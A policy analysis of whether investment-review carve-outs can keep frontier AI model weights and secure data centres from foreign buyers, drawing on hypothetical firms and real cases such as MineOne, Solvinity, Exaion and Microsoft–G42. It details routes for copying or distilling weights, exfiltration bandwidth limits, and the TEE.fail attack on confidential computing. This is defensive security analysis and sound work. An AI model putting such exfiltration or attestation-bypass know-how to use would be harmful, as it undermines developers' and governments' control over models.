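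Excluding "the weights" from the sale would not be enough. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI developers, also count as critical the research and software that could help a rival develop a comparable model, and the outputs a rival could use to imitate it. Marrowby would need a longer list:

| If this stays in the deal | What the foreign group could do with it |
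|---|---|
| Current weights | Run and modify the model at once |
| Older checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Continue training from a late one and get close to the current model for a fraction of the cost |
| Fine-tuned versions (copies with extra training for one task) | Run a model that still has most of the original's abilities |
| Training data | Train its own model without having to collect, clean and sort the data |
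| Training code | Repeat the training run with its own chips and much less trial and error |
| Research notes and methods | Copy what worked and avoid the experiments that failed |
| Evaluation tools | Find its own models' weak points, and train on any graded answers |
| Logs of questions and answers | Train another model to give similar answers |
| Staff who know all this | Rebuild much of it from memory |

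Fine-tuned versions are easy to overlook. Marrowby's contract program probably runs on one, and the file may be on the contract team's servers, which belong to the part of the company that the group is buying. Any bank that runs the program in its own data centre may also have a copy.

The value of each item depends on the buyer. Data and code are little use without the thousands of chips needed for a large training run, so a group with few chips would gain most from the finished weights. An AI developer with plenty of chips might gain more from the research notes, which could improve every later model it trains.

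Officials would also have to decide which models are sensitive enough to exclude. When the Treasury proposed new rules for American investment abroad in October 2026, it explained that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models" (quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace*, 2026). This is less of a problem in a single deal, because the agreement can name Marrowby's models and cover everything derived from them. But the agreement would also have to cover models Marrowby has not yet trained, or the next release would make the exclusion pointless.

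### Three ways to arrange the deal

There appears to be no public example of a government clearing a purchase on condition that the foreign buyer never receives a frontier model's weights. CFIUS agreements are confidential, so one may exist. In June 2026, MLex reported that Chris Pilkerton, who leads CFIUS at the Treasury, called AI "top of mind". Mark Skerry, a lawyer who advises companies on CFIUS reviews, said that AI agents were getting the closest scrutiny. MLex's report included no example of a deal with such a condition. Any comparison therefore has to rely on how models work and on related cases such as TikTok.

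Marrowby and the foreign group could choose between three structures:

- **Remote access.** The group buys the contract program and its customers. Marrowby's present owners keep the model and run it on their own servers, and the program sends it questions over the internet.
- **A separate domestic company.** The weights, code and researchers move to a new American company with American owners. The group buys what is left of Marrowby, and the new company runs the model for it.
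- **A ring-fence.** The group buys all of Marrowby, but its staff may not see or copy the weights. American directors and a security officer enforce the rule.

| Test | Remote access | Separate domestic company | Ring-fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The buyer never has the file | Old copies may remain in the company it buys | The buyer owns the company that has the file |
| Distillation | Possible through normal use | Possible through normal use | Possible through normal use and internal testing |
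| Staff movement | Researchers stay with the seller | Researchers must agree to move | Researchers work for the buyer's subsidiary |
| Updates | The buyer depends on the seller | The new company must pay for the next model | The company can keep improving the model |
| Pressure | The buyer is a customer | The buyer may be the main customer | The buyer is the owner |

As with Larkfield, the separation is safer if the sensitive part stays in the original company. Marrowby would move its contract program to a new company and sell that company, so the buyer would get servers that have never held the weights. This arrangement is close to remote access, though Marrowby could still end up with new owners.

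Remote access relies on officials treating a model as separate from a program that uses it, and they may not. Under the Treasury's proposed rules on outbound investment, a company that builds an agent on another company's model would itself count as an AI developer. CFIUS does not apply those rules, but the Treasury chairs CFIUS and could take a similar view of Marrowby's program.

### Distillation

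Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model until it gives similar ones. The new model may come close to the original on a narrow task such as checking contracts, but it is not an exact copy because it learns only from the questions the developer asked.

Distillation is hard to stop because it needs little data. A million answers of about 700 words each come to roughly 4 gigabytes of text, 1/500 the size of Marrowby's weights. The answers also go out by the same route as every customer's answers, so an alarm that detects large file transfers would not go off.

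The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committee was arguing for penalties on such extraction, and outsiders cannot easily tell which capabilities a developer distilled and which it developed itself. But if the finding is even partly right, distillation works well enough to matter, and the developers who used it did not need to buy an American company.

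A carve-out therefore can't rule out distillation, so officials would have to judge how much easier the deal makes it. The foreign group would have an agreement allowing heavy use and a good reason to send millions of questions about contracts. If the program came with logs of earlier answers, the group would have a training set on the first day.

The agreement could forbid the group to train models on the answers, limit how many answers it receives, and leave the logs with the model's owner. It could also withhold the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which are more useful for training a new model than the finished text. Someone could also watch for questions unrelated to contracts. A sudden run of questions about chip design would be easy to spot, but a large number of questions about contracts would look like normal use. These conditions would therefore protect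 the model's general abilities better than its skill at checking contracts, which the group paid for anyway.

With a ring-fence, the group's own engineers might also test the model to improve the program. Their questions would range more widely than customers' do, and the monitor would have less reason to call any of them suspicious.

### Staff, updates and pressure

With remote access, only the engineers who built the contract program would join the foreign group. They know what the model does well, but they may never have trained one. A separate domestic company would have to persuade the researchers to move, and any who stayed at Marrowby would become the group's employees. With a ring-fence, all the researchers would become the group's employees, and a transfer to one of its foreign offices could look like an ordinary promotion. The agreement could require approval for such transfers,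 but a researcher could still resign and apply for a job at the foreign office.

Whoever trains the next model has power over the contract program, because customers expect the program to improve as AI does. If the seller keeps the model, it could raise its prices or favour a competing program, and the buyer would have no replacement. A careful buyer would therefore pay less or ask for a reserve copy of the weights in case the supply ended, but handing over that copy would undo the carve-out.

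A separate domestic company has a different problem, because it has to pay for the next model while the income from the contract program goes to the foreign group. If it can't raise the money, the carve-out will have protected a model that soon becomes obsolete. A loan from the group would compromise the new company's independence, as it would at Larkfield. This structure therefore works best when the new company already has other large customers.

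The ring-fence is the best of the three for updates because it keeps the income, the researchers and the model together, but it is also the most exposed to pressure. An owner can weaken it without breaking any rule, for example by cutting the security budget or setting a deadline that staff can meet only by taking shortcuts. American officials similarly predicted that TikTok's staff would give in to pressure from China. A trustee who votes the owner's shares, as in other ring-fences, would help, but the owner would still decide whether to put more money into the company.

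When officials distrust the buyer, remote access is the safest of the three options because it depends least on the buyer's good behaviour. A ring-fence makes more sense when the buyer is from an allied country and mainly wants the profit.

### Proving that a copy is gone

If the foreign group ever has access to the weights, nobody can later prove that it has deleted them. An inspector can confirm that a file is no longer on a particular drive, but can't rule out that someone copied it to another drive earlier. A computer reads the same file whether it is running the model or copying the weights. HieFo's duty to certify that it had destroyed all copies of Emcore's designs had the same weakness, but the problem is worse with weights because a single missed file contains the entire model.

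Evidence that Marrowby collects before and during access is worth more than a certificate afterwards.

**Logs** can show which accounts opened the weights, when, and how much data left the network. If complete records show that only 50 gigabytes left in a year, nobody sent out a full copy over the network that year, since even the smaller half-byte version takes up 500 gigabytes. Network logs don't cover data carried out on a portable drive, so the site also needs a record of who entered and what they carried. Administrators can alter records, so the logs should go straight to a system that neither Marrowby nor its owner controls.

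**Sealed storage** comes closest to proof. Marrowby encrypts the weights wherever it stores them and locks the key inside special hardware, which releases it only to chips that pass attestation, a cryptographic check of their identity and software. Destroying the key later makes every encrypted copy useless, including unknown ones. The method fails if someone extracted the key or captured the weights while the chips were using them unencrypted. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in use, makes it harder to capture the weights this way.

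**Audits** can compare a list of every checkpoint with what is on the drives. An auditor can search for a file by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. Changing one number in the weights changes the code, so this method finds only unaltered copies. The auditor can also ask a model that the group has released unusual questions and compare its answers with those of Marrowby's model. Close matches would suggest that the group had copied or distilled Marrowby's model. If the group used its copy only in its own offices, the auditor would have no released model to test.

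Marrowby should therefore seal the weights and start the logs before it invites bidders to inspect the company. Clean logs would show that nobody copied the weights after that date, but not whether a departed engineer took a copy the year before.

### How much security a ring-fence would need

In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them by the attackers that each level can probably stop:

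| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions |

RAND's levels are still commonly used, and others have since tried to turn them into requirements. Thiergart and colleagues published a draft for level 5 in March 2026, as part of a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. They assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and they want AI developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

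Developers' own commitments have been lower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, set out to protect weights against most attackers, including criminals, corporate spies and its own employees. The policy covered state-sponsored programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard to protect against theft by states.

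A foreign owner doesn't fit neatly into these levels. An investor with no government ties is something like an insider, so level 3 might be enough. An owner with close ties to a rival state could combine an insider's access with a state's resources, so a ring-fence would need roughly level 5, which the industry is still working towards. Remote access keeps that owner outside the building. The owner could still try to hack Marrowby, but it could have done that without a deal.

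The draft standard shows what a serious ring-fence would involve. Weights would stay in a "weight enclave", an isolated system within a single building. Only software that the company had tested and signed in advance could run there. Two people would have to approve sensitive operations, and a physical limit would slow data leaving the enclave. With a limit of one megabit per second, for example, copying Marrowby's weights would take about six months instead of 27 minutes. A million answers for distillation could still leave in about nine hours, because the limit has to let ordinary answers through.

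These measures would also make the business harder to run. Researchers could not write and test code interactively inside the enclave, and training one model across several sites might become impossible. The wider network would have no outside connection, so it would suit a model that Marrowby used only internally. Marrowby would have to run the contract program, which serves customers over the internet, on a less protected system. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

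### Export controls on models

Export controls can also keep weights from foreigners, even when there is no deal. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded models whose weights were public.

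The control never had much practical effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule formally removed the control on weights, effective 19 November 2026. The new rule mainly restricts advanced chips and the data centres that rent out their computing power.

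Between those two dates, the government cut off access to a model without using a published rule. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but thought the finding too minor to justify the order.

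HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the export controls. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. On 26 June the government let a limited set of vetted users use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

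The order restricted use of a model that stayed on Anthropic's servers. The stated concern was what users could get the model to do, though a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal suggested that officials also worried about theft of the weights. Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export is a separate legal question. HSF Kramer cite a Politico report that the restrictions may have been illegal.

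For Marrowby, the episode shows a risk of remote access that doesn't come from the seller. A similar government order could cut the foreign group off from the model behind its contract program in an evening. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has already sued the government over a similar loss, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access significantly affected its business. A buyer would want a lower price for a program that Washington could disable, or the right to connect the program to another model.

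### What an investment condition adds

An investment condition can govern who owns and runs the company that has the weights, which export controls mostly do not regulate. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes guidance, issued with the January 2025 rule, for American cloud companies that train an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. The guidance treated this as a warning sign that the weights might end up abroad. A transfer between two companies in the United States is generally not an export, so the rule could do little more than caution the cloud company. If CFIUS had jurisdiction over the foreign parent's purchase of the subsidiary, it could forbid the subsidiary to hold the weights.

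A condition can also be more specific, covering Marrowby's logs, research notes, hiring and future models, and giving American directors the final say on security. It lasts until CFIUS ends it, whereas the June order lasted 18 days. But export controls also bind people who were never party to the deal. If both applied, the export rules would already cover sending the weights abroad, and the condition would mainly add control over governance and the foreign owner's conduct inside the United States.

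Now that the 2025 control is gone, no general American export rule specifically targets model weights, so a condition on the deal matters more. But CFIUS is also less likely to learn of the deal, because if Marrowby's weights need no licence, they do not trigger the compulsory filing for export-controlled technology. The foreign group might then complete the purchase and copy the weights before anyone in government asked about them.

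A new licensing rule for weights might also face a free speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. A condition that Marrowby accepts to get its sale cleared is probably less open to that challenge, unless it forbids Marrowby to publish its own model.

### Openly released weights

A carve-out does little to protect model weights that the developer has already published. A foreign group could download them without buying anything, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall a released model. An investment condition could stop the group from owning the company, but not from obtaining the weights.

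Models published by other companies also reduce the value of Marrowby's secret ones. The day after the June order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone may download and run. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government evaluators judged it comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. In May they had judged another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the frontier.

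This sets a rough limit on how long excluding the weights can help. If Marrowby's model is among the best in the world, the foreign group might be able to download something similar within a year. If it is already a year behind, something similar is probably public now. A few months' lead could still be worth protecting if the model could speed up AI research itself, the main case for which Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard. The gap could also widen if American companies found ways to prevent distillation, or if governments restricted publication. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reported in July that both Washington and Beijing had signalled plans to rein in open models.

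Developers who publish a model's weights often keep their training data, code and failed experiments private, and these help a rival build the next model. If Marrowby had published its model, officials could let the foreign group have that version and concentrate on the training materials, the researchers and the unreleased version.

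## Can a carve-out protect secure compute?

"Secure compute" means data centres and chips protected well enough to train, store or run sensitive models and government workloads. This hardware is easier to keep from a foreign owner than model weights are, because a chip or data centre can only be in one place at a time. Chris Pilkerton of the Treasury also listed "the actual data centers and the structures associated with that" among CFIUS's concerns in his June 2026 remarks on AI, according to MLex.

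Pellworth, a hypothetical American company, owns three data centres. The first hosts records and applications for federal agencies. The second, next door, rents AI chips to software companies. The third processes card payments and is a mile from an air base. A foreign infrastructure fund with ties to a rival government offers to buy all three.

### What a foreign owner could do

The fund's technicians could enter the server halls, where someone left alone at a rack for a few minutes can attach a device or swap a drive. Its administrators could usually read customers' programs without entering, through the software that starts, stops and moves those programs.

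The fund would also decide who gets capacity. In a shortage it could end a software company's contract and give the chips to a business it owns. It could ship the chips abroad, or leave them where they are and rent them over the internet to engineers in its own country. At the third site, it could put cameras and radio receivers within a mile of the runway.

Suppose CFIUS lets the fund buy only the chip site, and an American owner takes the other two:

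| Risk | Effect of the carve-out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Ends it at the two excluded sites | Staff and equipment that the sites share |
| Reading customers' workloads | Ends it if the excluded sites get their own management system | Workloads at the chip site |
| Cutting off or reallocating capacity | Protects the agencies and the payments customers | The chip site's customers have a foreign landlord |
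| Moving chips abroad | Protects chips at the excluded sites | Export controls have to cover the rest |
| Watching the air base | Ends it at the third site | The fund could buy other land nearby |

The carve-out protects the agencies and the air base well, but not the software companies, whose chips may also matter to the government. If the chip site draws 30 megawatts and each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site holds roughly 20,000 chips. Officials who worry about a national shortage of AI computing would have to treat the site as sensitive, leaving little for the fund to buy.

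### Where buildings are hard to divide

An inspector can count chips, check their serial numbers and compare the total with the electricity bill. Removing chips is also far more conspicuous than copying a model's weights. A thousand chips, at eight to a server, fill 125 servers, which weigh more than 16 tonnes at about 130 kilograms each.

The difficulty is the systems that connect the sites. Pellworth's engineers run all three from one control room with one management system, so an administrator at the chip site can restart a server at the agency site. If the fund bought the chip site with that system, it could gain access to the agencies' servers. To prevent this, Pellworth would have to build a second system, move the agency site onto it, replace every password and cut the connection. The old system would still contain floor plans, camera recordings and a list of which customer uses which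 machine, so the fund should receive a version without them.

Outside contractors also link the sites. The firm that maintains the cooling may log in remotely to all three, and someone who can switch off the cooling can shut down a data centre without touching a server. Night-shift technicians may cover both neighbouring buildings. The agencies' nightly backups may go to the chip site, in which case the fund would acquire a copy of the data that the carve-out was supposed to protect.

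The two neighbouring sites also share a substation. A new grid connection can take years, so one site would have to buy power through the other in the meantime. If the fund held the connection, the agencies would depend on the fund for electricity. The substation should therefore stay with the sensitive side, like Larkfield's test chamber.

France has treated even the outer parts of a network as sensitive. Eutelsat, a European satellite operator, planned to sell a majority stake in its ground antennas and related equipment to EQT, a Swedish fund, for about €550 million and rent them back. *M&A and Foreign Investment Control* (Lê Horovitz and Ghedira, 2026) reports that the economy minister refused the sale in January 2026. The government thought that the owner of the ground stations would gain access to communications and technical control, and might not keep the stations running in a crisis.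 It stressed that it objected to the sale of that part of the business, not to EQT's quality or nationality. No carve-out was possible because the deal consisted entirely of the equipment the government wanted to protect.

### The mining site near a missile base

The clearest American case about location involved a cryptocurrency mine, a data centre whose machines compete to earn bitcoin. MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought land in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2022 and installed mining equipment there. The site was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates nuclear missiles. MineOne did not file with CFIUS, which learned of the purchase from a tip. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Microsoft, which had a data centre nearby, had warned the committee about the mine.

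On 13 May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land within 120 days and to remove its equipment and the improvements it had made. The order cited the site's proximity to the base and the presence of specialised foreign equipment that could be used for spying.

The order dealt with the location and the machines separately. If it had only required a sale, a new American owner could have kept running the same equipment, and a receiver hidden in it might have kept working. CleanSpark, an American mining company, had agreed to buy the site a few days before the order, so mining in Cheyenne could continue under an acceptable owner with different machines.

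A carve-out was never a realistic option for MineOne, because it had bought a single site. At Pellworth, only one of the three buildings carries the air base risk, so the fund can leave that one out and buy the other two. Buyers can partly check for this risk in advance, because the government publishes a list of the installations its real estate rules cover. Dechert notes that the Treasury expanded the list in November 2024.

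### The tenant that moved out

Global Switch, a British data centre company, rented space in Sydney to Australia's Defence Department, which kept sensitive files there. In December 2016 a Chinese consortium bought 49% of Global Switch from its British owners for £2.4 billion.

The Sydney site stayed in the deal, and in 2017 the Australian government said that Defence would move its data out when its lease ended in 2020. Global Switch supplied the building, power and cooling, while its tenants ran their own servers, so the department could leave without dividing the company. According to Australian press reports, Defence later extended its lease by several years, though it said it had moved its most sensitive data.

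Moving one tenant out of a data center doesn't protect the other customers. In Pellworth's case, the agencies could also move to another provider before the fund took over, but only if one had space for them. In 2024, HMC Capital, an Australian investment company, agreed to buy Global Switch's Australian business for about A$1.9 billion. The sale separated the Australian site from its Chinese owners about eight years after they first invested.

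### Cerebras and G42

A foreign investor in a chip company could learn its designs and influence who gets its chips. Cerebras, a Californian company, makes AI chips. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, bought about 1% of it for $40 million in 2021, according to The Circuit's *Cerebras raises $5.5B ahead of Nasdaq debut in landmark IPO*. G42 then agreed to buy another $335 million of shares, which would have taken its stake above 5%. It was also Cerebras's main customer, accounting for 83% of revenue in 2023, according to GovCon Wire's *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public*.

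The companies gave CFIUS a voluntary notice about a sale of voting shares. According to NBC Miami, they later changed the agreement to non-voting shares and withdrew the notice, arguing that a purchase without votes should not need a review. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) dates the request to withdraw to September 2024, but in March 2025 the case was still delaying Cerebras's stock market listing. On 31 March Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

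The switch to non-voting shares was a limit on G42's investor rights and not a carve-out, because the companies removed nothing from the deal. It is the only change they have made public, and CFIUS may have set other terms in private. The switch kept G42 from voting on how Cerebras was run, but it did not restrict G42's access to technical information, which an investor can receive without a vote.

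The change of shares also left G42's influence as a customer untouched. A company that earns four-fifths of its revenue from one buyer will listen to that buyer, whatever kind of shares the buyer holds. Cerebras's 2026 agreement to supply OpenAI with more than 750 megawatts of computing, worth $10 billion according to The Circuit, may have reduced G42's influence more than the change of shares did.

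The chips that Cerebras installed for G42 abroad came under export controls, which are separate from foreign investment review. If the US government had wanted to stop them reaching a third country, it would have needed conditions on the export licences.

### Exaion, cleared with conditions

Two European governments have recently reviewed American purchases of computing companies. France set conditions on one, the Netherlands blocked the other, and neither government publicly excluded any assets.

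In August 2025 MARA, an American bitcoin miner, agreed to pay $168 million for 64% of Exaion, a subsidiary of the French state electricity company EDF. EDF says Exaion operates high-performance data centres and provides secure cloud and AI services. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, objected that Exaion's customers processed sensitive data and that American law would apply to the company under MARA's control. The Assemblée nationale record *Cession d'Exaion par EDF* shows that he also expected MARA's stake to rise to 75%.

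Bloomberg Law's *France Clears Sale of EDF Data Center Unit to Bitcoin Miner MARA* (2026) reported on 20 February that the sale had closed, on condition that a French investor took a stake. That investor, French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel's holding company NJJ, was to buy 10% of MARA's French subsidiary. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Foreign investment control in France*, the state also required that Exaion, the data center unit, keep its activity in France and that French investors appoint a majority of the board. MARA got three seats, EDF's investment arm three and NJJ one, and Exaion's chief executive and co-founder also joined the board.

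These terms resemble a weak ring-fence. They make it harder for MARA to close the French data centres or move the work abroad. The published conditions do not bar MARA's staff from Exaion's systems, though unpublished ones might. The published conditions also do not address Latombe's point about American law. A French majority on the board could refuse to hand over customers' data, but an American court might still decide that MARA, with 64% of the shares, had enough control to produce it.

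*French Treasury approves MARA's acquisition of Exaion, EDF non-compete* (Harper, 2026) cites a report that officials accepted a clause barring EDF from high-performance computing, AI and bitcoin mining for two years, except as an electricity supplier. If so, the state gave up the easiest way to replace Exaion should MARA let French customers down, since EDF has the power stations and used to own the business.

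### Solvinity, blocked

In November 2025 Kyndryl, an IT services company that IBM spun off, agreed to buy Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider, for about €100 million. Solvinity runs the platform for DigiD, the login that more than 16 million people use for Dutch tax, health and pension services. CSIS's *The Kyndryl-Solvinity Case* notes that Solvinity also runs the infrastructure for the government's message portal and for companies' official filings.

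The Dutch state's lawyers concluded that some American laws with effect abroad would apply to Solvinity under Kyndryl's ownership, according to *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The best known of these is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Officials were negotiating with both companies over data security, control and continuity of service, while two government customers were separately negotiating technical safeguards for their own systems.

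CSIS reports that Parliament recommended taking DigiD, the government's login service, away from Solvinity before the takeover, which would have been close to a carve-out. The sensitive part of the deal was a contract, because the government owned DigiD and, as CRN's *Kyndryl-Solvinity Deal Block Signals Growing Acquisition Barriers For US IT Firms* notes, the purchase would not have included it. The government could have moved DigiD to another provider without using investment law.

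But a country can't switch its login system quickly. Solvinity's contract ran until August 2028, and officials were extending it by two years. According to Cybernews' *Dutch government delivers final blow to Kyndryl's Solvinity acquisition*, the minister Eric van der Burg had already approved the extension and said he had no authority to reverse it.

The state secretary for the economy, Willemijn Aerdts, prohibited the purchase on 25 May 2026, 185 days after Kyndryl notified it. The average Dutch investigation takes about 45 days. She wrote in her letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), that she acted then because there were serious signs that the companies were about to complete the deal. Prompers and Coleman, of the law firm Linklaters, write that officials had discussed remedies and found them insufficient. They add that the Dutch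 telecoms law allowed a wider test than national security, and that she based the decision on the public interest.

The detailed reasons are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether officials considered a sale without the government contracts. In July, a Rotterdam judge refused to suspend the ban because Solvinity could wait for the internal review without irreversible harm. But the court noted that the state secretary still had to assess whether something less than a ban would be enough, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition on public interest concerns*. After that review, Aerdts upheld the ban on 13 October, according to 1848.nl's *Afronding bezwaarprocedure voorgenomen overname van Solvinity* (2026).

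Kyndryl accepted that it could not complete the deal, but Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* reports that Solvinity's owner has appealed to the courts. The court could still ask why a smaller deal would not have worked.

Both cases involved American buyers and similar worries about American law, so the outcome probably depended on the services the companies provided. France could tolerate some risk at Exaion because Exaion's customers have other providers. Millions of people depend on DigiD every day and have no alternative. The comparison is also uneven because, under Dutch rules, officials publish nothing about a telecoms case unless they prohibit the deal completely. The public would not know if they had cleared another purchase on condition that a government contract be moved first.

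### Encryption instead of a change of owner

A customer can also protect its data with encryption, without changing who owns the data centre. With customer-held keys, the customer encrypts its files and keeps the key on a system the data centre's owner cannot reach. If a foreign government orders the owner to hand over the files, the government gets only scrambled data. This works for storage and backups. It is less useful for a running service, because a computer normally has to decrypt data before it can work on it, and the owner's administrators may be able to read the data then.

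Confidential computing covers that gap, using the same attestation check as the sealed storage for Marrowby's weights. It works roughly as follows:

1. The customer's program starts inside a protected part of the processor's memory.
2. The processor records exactly which software has started and signs the record with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The customer's own key server, somewhere else, checks the signature and the software.
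4. If both are right, it sends the key to the protected area, and the program decrypts and processes the data there.
5. The processor encrypts anything it writes to the rest of the memory, so administrators who look there see only scrambled data.

For Pellworth's agencies, the two methods would have very different effects on the five risks:

| Risk | Customer-held keys | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
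| Physical access | Protects stored files | Stops casual snooping but not a well-prepared attack on the machine |
| Reading customers' workloads | Protects stored files | Hides data in use from administrators |
| Cutting off or reallocating capacity | No protection | No protection |
| Moving chips abroad | No protection | No protection |
| Watching the air base | No protection | No protection |

Vulnerability to physical attack matters most when the owner is the suspect. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published the TEE.fail attack. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, placed between a server's memory and its circuit board, they extracted secrets that the processors use to prove they are genuine. With such a secret, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the customer's key server will send it the key. Intel and AMD do not promise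 that their technology will prevent physical attacks of this kind. A tenant can accept that risk if it trusts the people who run the building, but a hostile owner can take as long as it likes to attack the machines.

Confidential computing also requires the customer to trust the chipmaker instead of the owner. An American agency worried about a Chinese owner might trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia. But all three are American, so relying on one of them would have added to the Dutch government's worries about American law.

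Encryption also doesn't stop an owner from seeing when a customer is busy, how much data it sends and where. A login service's record that someone connected to a hospital's website at two in the morning could be revealing even if no files were decrypted.

In the Solvinity case, the Dutch government could have protected much of the stored DigiD data from an American order by holding the encryption keys itself, but this would not have stopped someone from switching DigiD off. Nieuws.nl lists a shutdown among the fears about the deal, along with demands for data, and reports that Kyndryl could promise parliament only its best efforts. A government that can't tolerate an interruption needs a second copy of the service, running under another owner and ready to take over. Setting up that copy is most of the work of moving the service out.

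Encryption is a reasonable substitute for a carve-out when the owner is from a friendly country, the customer can survive an outage, and outsiders check who enters the server halls. Pellworth's fund is not from a friendly country, and the agencies would still be safer in a building the fund didn't own.

### American technology inside Gulf data centres

In the Gulf the positions are reversed, because the foreign company owns the data centre and the United States wants to keep its chips and models walled off inside it. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud.

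The deal came with an assurance agreement that the companies negotiated with the American and Emirati governments. G42 had used Huawei equipment, and AGBI reports that G42 had to cut ties with Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States to get the investment cleared. Microsoft described the assurance agreement as a binding contract between the two companies, backed by both governments. In May 2024 Smith told Reuters that if G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it would not depend on Emirati courts.

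Model weights were the hardest part to protect. Smith said Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area of a G42 data centre that G42's staff could not enter. Under this carve-out, G42 would own the land, building and power supply, while Microsoft would control one room and the machines in it.

The room would depend on its surroundings, as Pellworth's agency site depends on its substation. G42 could cut the power, and the Emirati government could seize the building, whatever an arbitrator in London later decided. The agreement therefore protects the technology much better from G42's ordinary staff than from the Emirati government.

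Later terms gave American companies a larger role in running the data centres. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to reach 5 gigawatts, which G42 would build and American companies would help to run. OpenAI and Oracle were to operate its first large project, Stargate UAE. The Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones and to stop chips being diverted to other countries. In November the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, with each allowed up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish in full.

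These terms cover some of Pellworth's risks better than a carve-out would, and they don't depend on who owns the building. American operators control who logs in, and reports on the chips' location make it harder to move them unnoticed. A licence can also limit which customers use the chips.

American officials also have leverage over G42 that CFIUS lacks over a buyer after a sale. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so G42 has to keep asking for new ones. If it moved chips to China or let forbidden customers use them, Washington could block the next shipment. Once Pellworth's fund owned the chip site, it might also need new American chips, but it could buy older ones from dealers or sell the site and keep the profit.

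The threat works only while G42 wants American chips more than anything it could get by breaking the rules. If Chinese chips became good enough, it would have less to lose, and the chips already in Abu Dhabi would still be there. U.S. officials could cut off updates and spare parts, but they could not collect the machines without the Emirates' permission.
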